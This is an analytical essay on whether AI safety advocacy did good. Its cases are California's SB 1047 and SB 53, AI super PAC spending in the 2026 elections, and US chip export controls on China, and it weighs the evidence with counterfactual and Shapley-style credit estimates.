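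SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, a youth group called Encode Justice, and a progressive nonprofit that wanted the state to build a computing cluster for researchers. Scott Alexander told their side on his blog Astral Codex Ten, using anonymous sources. Elon Musk and the actors' union supported the bill, and so did Anthropic after some changes to it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides worked out together.

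In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", and ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. Alexander didn't believe this was his real reason, because the bill's opponents had wanted to spare small models. He guessed that Newsom was repaying donors such as the investor Ron Conway. But Newsom also wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised to work with legislators on another approach. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he recruited experts to advise the state on the day of the veto.

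### New state laws and attempts to override them

Newsom's experts published their report in June 2025. They recommended more transparency from AI companies, and Wiener expanded SB 53, a narrow bill of his, to follow their advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Project Liberty notes that SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and that SB 1047 had steeper penalties. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement and annual audits.

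New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version that December. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

Meanwhile, some members of Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025. According to The Markup (2025), senators cut it to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of a $500 million fund, then removed it altogether on 1 July. Congress took up the idea again in November (Future of Life Institute, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, 2025), and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

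Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and nonprofits, launched on 25 August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) describes how Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose win rate came up earlier, and shared its spokesman, Josh Vlasto. Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic, launched a few months later to support candidates who want stronger safeguards.

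### Alex Bores and the money

In November 2025 Leading the Future named Alex Bores as its first target (Bellan, 2025, *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*). Bores, a New York state assemblyman, had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

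This was a strange victory for opponents of regulation, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wants a moratorium on building data centres (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). He was also the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million (Fortune, 2026). Leading the Future itself says it supports the RAISE Act, according to CNBC.

The attacks may not have hurt Bores much either. He was reportedly polling in single digits before they began, and he finished second. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), the heavy advertising had mostly made him better known. But Public First was spending nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future was to hurt him, so his rise doesn't show that the attacks backfired.

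The main purpose of such spending may be to frighten other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, accused advocates of trying to spin an embarrassing loss. Brad Carson of Public First said he would welcome another fight like it because it had drawn attention to AI safety. Both comments are in a news report reproduced by Encode (formerly Encode Justice). To find out who was right, someone could check whether state legislators, especially those planning to run for Congress, became less willing to sponsor AI bills after November 2025.

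Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections differ by a factor of five, mostly because they cover different things. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts only the two main networks, and only in primaries. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) separates money raised from money spent. Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* repeats a Washington Post figure for what AI companies had put into campaigns nationwide, which presumably includes state races and money that committees hadn't yet spent.

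| Total | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50.7 million | The two main networks' spending in congressional primaries | Sledge |
| $55.5 million | AI committees' spending in federal races up to mid-August | Jenkins |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle | Stan |
| $107 million | Money that AI committees had raised by mid-August | Jenkins |
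| Over $185 million | AI companies' money for campaigns nationwide, by June | Gadget Review |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

About $170 million of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency groups, which leaves about $80 million for AI, consistent with Stan's figure. All of these totals include money from people who want more regulation, so none of them measures how much the industry spent against it. In the Bores race, almost two-thirds of the two networks' spending supported him.

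Spending estimates for that race also vary slightly. Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3 million, while WYSU reports more than $23 million from groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, about the same as the sum of Stan's two amounts. The reports may cover different dates or committees.

### What happened in November

After the primaries, Leading the Future mostly avoided close races. It had spent only $7.4 million on general election contests by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Among candidates in competitive races, it spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

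Candidates who favoured regulation did well. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican congressman after Public First's network spent $600,000 against the incumbent (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs supporters of AI and data centre regulation, won all six of its races (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*).

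But most of these candidates were Democrats, and Democrats won nearly everywhere. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, called the election the party's best result since Watergate by some metrics, and didn't think AI had decided many votes for Congress. Stan cites a tally of the closest races, where most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had mainly been rewarding support for AI regulation, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future.

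Two polls with very different figures for how much AI mattered to voters can both be right, because they measured different things. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a national poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite another in which 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. A voter has only one most important issue but can call any number of things major, and more people in the second poll chose corruption and the cost of living than AI or data centres.

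### Why the public turned against AI

SB 1047 would deserve some credit for the November results only if it had helped turn voters against unregulated AI. Four other explanations have more evidence.

The evidence is strongest for anger about data centres, because people voted on them directly. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. Most of these advertisements linked the companies to living costs or corruption. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them, but the advertisements are still some evidence of what voters care about, because candidates pay to test their messages before buying airtime.

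Fear of losing jobs probably mattered too. Sledge lists it with data centres as a reason the industry pulled back, and messages about jobs did best in the ranking experiment by Trippenbach and colleagues. The effect of this fear on votes is harder to isolate, since people worried about their jobs were also worried about the economy in general.

Security incidents seem to have influenced Congress more than voters. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse reports that legislators from both parties were floating proposals after several serious incidents. By May, new models with strong hacking abilities had already made AI safety much more visible in Washington (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*).

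The resignations came too late to explain much of the change. AI money was already meeting resistance in the June 2026 primaries, three months before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. His warning may have added to public concern that autumn, and one Montana advertisement featured a safety researcher talking about extinction. A pollster who had asked the same question weekly from August to October could measure how much opinion moved after Coxon resigned.

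All four of these causes would have existed without SB 1047. The bill may have taught some legislators and activists how to write AI legislation, but probably few voters in South Carolina were thinking about a California bill from 2024.

### Did SB 1047 lead to SB 53?

There is a strong case that SB 1047 helped bring about SB 53. Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about the dangers of AI. He responded to the bill by promising another approach and recruiting experts, and SB 53 grew out of their report. Wiener wrote both bills. Nathan Calvin, a central figure behind SB 53, had earlier worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, according to Encode. Even the California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed SB 1047, expected work on new standards in 2025 (CalChamber).

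SB 1047 contributed to SB 53, but California might have passed something similar anyway. Leading companies had promised the White House in 2023 to test their models, and Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. New York's law is weaker evidence that California would have acted anyway than it looks, because its drafters could learn from the fight over SB 1047.

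The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose the sponsors had proposed something like SB 53 in 2024 and Newsom had been 60% likely to sign it. If such a law does 1 unit of good a year, choosing the stronger bill lost an expected 0.6 units through delay. Right after the veto, the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections. SB 53 contains both, which suggests that a smaller bill could have succeeded earlier. But companies may have tolerated SB 53 only because they remembered SB 1047, in which case the 60% is much too high.

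### Did SB 1047 provoke the super PAC?

Several opponents of SB 1047 later funded the super-PAC Leading the Future. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* names Andreessen Horowitz, which led a misleading campaign against the bill, and Conway. They set up the super-PAC to oppose strict AI regulation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). This looks like counter-mobilisation, organised opposition that an effort provokes or strengthens.

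But Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had announced in December 2023, two months before SB 1047 existed, that it would "for the first time" support candidates according to their views on technology. The firm then helped fund Fairshake, whose claimed success in 2024 gave the AI industry a model to copy. Brockman and the other backers hadn't made the same public pledge, so the firm's announcement accounts for only part of the money.

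The timing also suggests other motives. Opponents of SB 1047 had little reason to start a $100 million network mainly over that bill eleven months after defeating it. The federal moratorium had failed much more recently, and by mid-2025 companies faced AI bills in many states. Wiener and Bores announced their campaigns for Congress in the same week of October 2025 (Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*), and the network chose Bores as its first target. A group seeking revenge for SB 1047 would probably have started with Wiener, although he may have looked harder to beat.

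Process tracing would require evidence that mostly isn't public:

| Evidence to look for | What it could show | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newsom's plans before SB 1047 | Whether he already wanted a law on the most powerful models | A 2023 order on assessing AI risks |
| Drafts of the experts' report and SB 53 | How much came from the old bill | Shared author and advocates, and some similar provisions |
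| Messages among the network's founders before August 2025 | Whether they mentioned SB 1047, the moratorium or Fairshake | Launch statements, but no private messages |
| Donors' plans for 2026 made before SB 1047 | Whether they would have given as much anyway | Andreessen Horowitz's pledge, without an amount |

Donors' own explanations would be weak evidence, since those who want to discourage future bills have a reason to say the last one provoked them. Messages from the weeks after the moratorium failed would be far better evidence. On current evidence, SB 1047 probably shaped SB 53 a good deal but accounts for only a small part of the industry's spending.

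The harm done by that spending is also uncertain. Public First said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, and its organisers attributed the surge partly to a backlash against the industry's super PACs (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). If SB 1047 provoked some of the industry's spending, it also indirectly helped the other side raise money.

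### How the verdict changes with the date

An example with invented numbers shows how much a judgment of SB 1047 depends on when it is made. Suppose SB 53 does 4 units of good, half of which would have come without SB 1047. Suppose also that when the network launched, the industry's election money seemed likely to do 3 units of harm, 70% of which would have happened anyway. After the midterms, an observer lowers the estimated harm to 1 unit because so much of the money failed.

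| Date of judgment | Latest event | Full credit and blame | Only the difference SB 1047 made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes the bill | 0 | 0 |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches | −3 | −0.9 |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | +1 | +1.1 |
| November 2026 | Many of the industry's candidates lose | +3 | +1.7 |

Right after the veto, Alexander thought Newsom had ensured that nothing would be regulated, and some supporters threatened to come back with allies who would write a harsher bill. Eleven months later, in August 2025, the bill looked like a harmful mistake, but five weeks after that it looked like a success. By these numbers, anyone who judged the bill in August would have wrongly concluded that it did more harm than good.

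The verdict could easily change again. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. If Congress overrode SB 53 so soon that that state law did only 1 unit of good in total, the difference SB 1047 made would fall to 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, not counting any influence SB 1047 had on the federal law.

### Dividing the credit among sponsors, opponents and governor

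A small Shapley calculation can treat the sponsors, the industry opponents and the governor as three actors, with the legislature in the background. The sponsors take part by proposing SB 1047, the opponents by campaigning and funding elections, and the governor by making his own decisions about AI laws. If he neither signs nor vetoes the bill in time, it becomes law under California's rules.

Let x be the value SB 1047 would have had as a law. Supporters might put x at +10 if they think the bill would have prevented disasters, and opponents might put it at −6 if they think it would have driven useful research out of California. Let r be the share of SB 53's 4 units of value that would have come without the sponsors. A reasonable range for r might be 0.25 to 0.75. Let s be the share of the election money's 3 units of harm that would have come without the sponsors. A reasonable range for s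 might be 0.5 to 0.9.

| Who takes part | What happens | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Nothing | 0 |
| Sponsors | SB 1047 becomes law | x |
| Opponents | Some election money anyway | −3s |
| Governor | Perhaps a law like SB 53 anyway | 4r |
| Sponsors and opponents | SB 1047 becomes law, and the industry retaliates | x − 3 |
| Sponsors and governor | With no lobby against it, he signs SB 1047 | x |
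| Opponents and governor | Perhaps a mild law, and some election money | 4r − 3s |
| All three | Veto, SB 53 and the election money | +1 |

Averaging what the sponsors add over all six orders of joining gives:

sponsors' share = ⅔x − 2r + 1.5s − ⅙

Whether the sponsors' share is positive or negative depends almost entirely on x, the value of a law that never took effect. The sponsors' share changes by almost 11 units as x goes from −6 to +10, but by only 1 across the whole range of r and 0.6 across that of s. The share is positive for every allowed r and s if x is above about 1.4, and negative for all of them if x is below about −1.0.

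With r at 0.5 and s at 0.7, the shares are:

| Value of SB 1047 as a law (x) | Sponsors | Opponents | Governor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +10 | +6.6 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| +3 | +1.9 | −2.2 | +1.3 |
| 0 | −0.1 | −1.2 | +2.3 |
| −6 | −4.1 | +0.8 | +4.3 |

The rows add up to 1, the value of what actually happened, but the actors trade places. If SB 1047 would have been very good, the governor gets a negative share for vetoing it. If it would have been very bad, even the opponents come out ahead, despite the harm their election money did. (If Newsom would have vetoed the bill even without an industry lobby, and later signed SB 53, the weight on x falls from two-thirds to a half, which still leaves it the most important number.)

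The with-and-without comparison doesn't use x. Given what the opponents and the governor did, the sponsors made a difference of 4(1 − r) − 3(1 − s), which is between −0.5 and +2.7 for these ranges. It is negative only if, without the sponsors, SB 53 would mostly have happened and much of the election money would not have been spent. Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, two people who disagree about whether it was a good bill could still agree that proposing it did some net good.

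The NESS test also leaves out x, since a law that never took effect can't have caused anything. Under that test, the sponsors, the opponents and the governor probably all caused the veto. The sponsors very probably also caused SB 53, because the set of conditions that produced it included Newsom's promise and his use of experts, both responses to their bill. They also helped cause Leading the Future if its founders counted the fight over SB 1047 as a reason to give, which is likely but unproven for Andreessen Horowitz and Conway.

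Those findings would stay the same even if r and s were both 1, meaning that California would have got an equally good law and the industry would have spent just as much without SB 1047. In that case, the sponsors would have caused both outcomes without making a difference to either. Better estimates of r and s would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to sponsor the next bill, and the first people to ask would be Newsom's advisers and the industry's donors.

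## Chip export controls and rivalry with China

SB 1047 never took effect, but American controls on selling AI chips to China have been in force since October 2022, so people can study what happened next. They still disagree about whether the controls made AI safer, and there is little public evidence of how much AI safety advocates influenced the policy.

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, most of which are designed by the American company Nvidia. According to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the rules of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or parts for a supercomputer. They also covered the machines that make advanced chips, and stopped Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories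 without a licence. The bureau said that China used such technology to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses, but didn't mention the danger that AI might escape human control.

The government has since changed the rules many times, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
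| October 2023 | Limits extended to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to get round them | Tighter |
| December 2024 | New limits on advanced memory and more machines | Tighter |
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, to limit chip exports to most countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump administration drops the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
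| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell China the stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | New limits on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Tighter |

An evaluator has to specify which version of the export controls they are judging, because critics may have different ones in mind. Someone who blames the controls for provoking China may be thinking of the 2022 rules, while someone who calls them a failure may be thinking of the rules on the H200 chip.

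### Who brought the controls about

National security officials' role in the export controls is well documented. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), a law firm's summary, notes that President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had previewed the new approach in a speech three weeks earlier. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American technology and from foreign factories that used it. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive, also recommended keeping China at least two generations behind in chipmaking.

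People worried about AI risk contributed something to the export controls. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank whose analysts published detailed proposals for controlling chipmaking machines. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked on extinction risks at Oxford, and in 2021 he took a White House job on technology and national security. All of this is on the record, but no public document shows that officials would have written different rules without it. Many of the think tank's staff were also ordinary security analysts with no special fear of superintelligence.

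Agreeing with a policy is even weaker evidence of having influenced it. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 that argue for tighter controls, but it did so years after the first ones took effect. (It also competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back.)

The best-documented immediate cause of the November 2026 rule is a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal as calling the "long-awaited" rule a sign of the scandal's influence. If the rule was already expected, the scandal may mainly have affected its timing. The House had already passed a bill on the same loophole.

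The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, however, cites three people who said the head of the bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### The case that the controls reduced risk

The controls seem to have left Chinese developers with much less computing power. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI compared the two companies by multiplying the number of chips each makes by the performance of each chip. They expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, and its latest flagship is about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300. The total computing power of Huawei's chips is therefore about 25 times smaller. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, partly because the controls deny China the machines that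 print the densest chips.

Satellite photographs support the same conclusion. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They put its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, and even the top of the range would be about an eighth.

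Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Some chips still reach China despite the controls. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the scale of the smuggling. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips involved may have reached China.

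Chinese developers have been able to rent chips in foreign data centres legally, and this may matter more than smuggling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign data centres at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If Huawei's chips average half an H100 each, like its flagship, its 2026 output is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s. The November rule makes foreign data centres identify their Chinese users and requires licences for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, so it could hurt Chinese developers more than several of the earlier changes did.

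The usual safety argument for limiting China's computing power is that a country with a wide lead can slow down and work on safety. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and argues that it will matter more as AI improves, because more chips will mean more AI researchers and workers. If that is right, the United States could give up a few months without losing the race. But the lead doesn't make AI safer if the government uses it to go even faster.

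The controls might also help the United States get an agreement with China to limit dangerous AI. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) says that an American slowdown would need reciprocal Chinese restraint, and the United States could offer to relax the controls in return. But a president who uses that concession in trade talks can't offer it again for limits on AI. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China during a fragile trade truce.

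### The case that they raised it

Critics think the controls intensified the race, because a government that sees a rival trying to hold it back in AI has more reason to treat AI as a matter of national survival. But the controls can't have started China's interest in AI, since Beijing had published a national plan for it in 2017. ChatGPT also came out a month after the controls, and Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe in *Beyond DeepSeek* how it made Chinese commentators ask why the breakthrough hadn't happened in China. The rush to build language models that followed in China would probably have happened without the controls.

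The controls also gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, and those sales pay for Huawei to improve them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls Huawei the centre of what China has left now that Washington is closing off American chips. How much this matters depends on when AI becomes dangerous. Someone who expects the decisive years to come before 2030 has little reason to worry about the growth of Chinese chipmaking if Huawei stays four years behind until then, but if those years come in 2040, the controls may have left the United States unable to cut China off when it matters most.

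Chip scarcity may also have encouraged more efficient methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the 2022 rules. Its founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with far more chips can use them too, and scarcity in China may have sped up AI development everywhere. But every AI developer saves money by training more efficiently, so others would probably have found many of these methods soon anyway.

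Lost trust is the hardest harm to measure. Chinese officials who believe that Americans want to hold their country back may see talk of AI safety as another attempt to do so. Anthropic takes the opposite view, that a wide American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety, but both views are guesses about how people in Beijing will react.

The broadest version of this criticism comes from a commenter on a forum for effective altruists, who guessed, with great uncertainty, that the behind-the-scenes policy work of people worried about AI did more harm than good overall. The commenter included the chip controls, help in drafting the European Union's AI Act, the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves, and Biden's executive order on AI. The commenter saw the chip controls as one driver of the arms race. On this view, people doing behind-the-scenes work often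 can't say that they fear extinction, so they attach their cause to more political worries, and it suffers when power changes hands.

The last part fits the executive order much better than the controls. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but he kept most of the controls and has now extended them. The complaint about hidden motives is harder to dismiss. Officials justified the controls as a way to beat China, and that justification gives them no reason to slow down once they are ahead. Advocates who supported the controls because they feared AI itself may have strengthened the argument that their own country has to win.

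### How far behind Chinese models are

If the controls worked, Chinese models should lag further behind American ones than they otherwise would. Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these estimates also reflect the gap between China and the United States, but only roughly.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. He measured each open model's gap from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. When Moonshot launched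 the model, eleven days before releasing the weights, the gap was 53 days.

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight models and the frontier with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The size of the gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap roughly twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones.

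| Estimate | Compared on | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
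| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

### Why the gap doesn't show what the controls did

*Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, says that the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025, when the controls had been in force for more than two years. The gap might have closed completely without the controls, so its narrowing doesn't show that they failed.

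The last line for Raschka shows how much besides export controls affects the gap. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is 84 days further behind than Kimi, even though Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* cites limited capital, along with the controls, as a reason Chinese labs are short of computing power.

Measuring the gap in months also distorts it, because faster progress in the United States can make China look closer even when the difference in model scores stays the same. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May corresponded to 8 points on its index, so American models were gaining about 2 points a month. If they gained 4 points a month, the same 8 points would be a gap of two months.

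Copying is the biggest problem, because Chinese companies have used distillation to learn from American models. Suppose they are five months behind. If copying takes five months off whatever the gap would otherwise be, they would be ten months behind without it. If the controls account for four of those ten months, dropping the controls would have left a gap of one month. But perhaps a company can copy an American model in about five months however few chips it has. Then the gap would be five months with or without the controls, so a five-month gap is consistent with the controls adding four months or none.

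Kimi K3.1 Pro is a partial test of whether Chinese models depend on distillation, because it came out after American companies had strengthened their defences against it. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, treats the model as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on copying, and reports that Moonshot credits the preceding model's gains to its own designs. One model is enough to refute the claim of total reliance, but Moonshot could still have learned a good deal from outputs that it or others collected earlier.

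The next year may not settle the question either. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightens its limits on chips and distillation at the same time. If it does, the gap alone won't show which limit was responsible.

The gap also measures only the difference between each side's best models. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips might match the rival's best model but run far fewer copies of it. Being able to run more copies is the kind of advantage Parrack has in mind. Concentrating chips in fewer projects could partly offset this advantage. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that American chips are split among many companies, so China could catch up by putting more of its own into one project.

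### Is there a country to compare China with?

A synthetic control, which is a weighted average of unaffected countries, can't give a credible comparison for China. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the average can't exceed its highest member, and before October 2022 China was ahead of every country except the United States in building large AI models. The United States can't be included because the export controls were meant to help it.

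The export controls also affected the other countries that might serve as a comparison for China. Malaysia and Singapore gained data centres that serve Chinese customers. Companies in France or South Korea could buy chips that Nvidia might otherwise have sold to China, and they can also build on the open models that Chinese companies released. Comparing China with its own past fails too, because ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the first rules and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

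Comparing companies within China looks more promising. Some had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the rules or rented them abroad, and others hadn't. If the companies with few chips fell behind in the work that needs the most computing power but kept up in the rest, that would be decent evidence that the controls slowed them. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because companies with few chips can copy the methods that companies with more chips publish. It also wouldn't show whether slowing those companies made the world safer.

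### The policy and the advocates' part in it

Whether the controls did net good is a different question from whether the advocates who supported them did. The advocates' contribution is roughly:

contribution = (p₁ − p₀) × V + D

Here V is the value of the controls, p₁ is the chance of getting them with the advocates' help, p₀ is the chance without it, and D is the value of anything else the advocacy did. The table uses invented numbers and sets D to zero.

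| Value of the controls (V) | Chance without advocates (p₀) | Chance with them (p₁) | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +20 | 98% | 99% | +0.2 |
| −20 | 98% | 99% | −0.2 |
| +20 | 60% | 90% | +6 |
| −20 | 60% | 90% | −6 |

In the first two rows, the advocates were almost completely replaceable, so they contributed very little to the policy's large effect, whichever side is right about China. Side effects can then determine whether the advocates did more good than harm. If their visible support did 0.5 units of harm by making Chinese scientists trust them less, their contribution in the first row falls from 0.2 to −0.3, even though the controls did 20 units of good.

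For the controls of October 2022, the first two rows are probably closer to the truth. Officials in both parties wanted to hold China back, a national commission had recommended something similar, and the Huawei restrictions had shown how to do it. So the forum commenter could be right that the controls fed an arms race but wrong to blame safety advocates for much of the damage. For the same reason, those who are proud of the controls should claim little credit for them.

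Advocates may have had more effect on the details. Suppose the limits on chipmaking machines did either 8 units of good or 8 units of harm, and the think tank's research raised the chance of including them from 80% to 90%. Its contribution would then be 0.8 units, four times that in the first two rows, and still have the same sign as the policy.

The later decisions were also less certain than the first. Since 2025 the government has banned the H20 and then allowed it, and has approved the H200 while restricting rented chips. When a decision is close, a well-timed report or a few meetings might shift the odds by several percentage points. Advocates who work on chips now are therefore less replaceable than advocates were in 2022, and they have more reason to find out whether the controls make AI safer.
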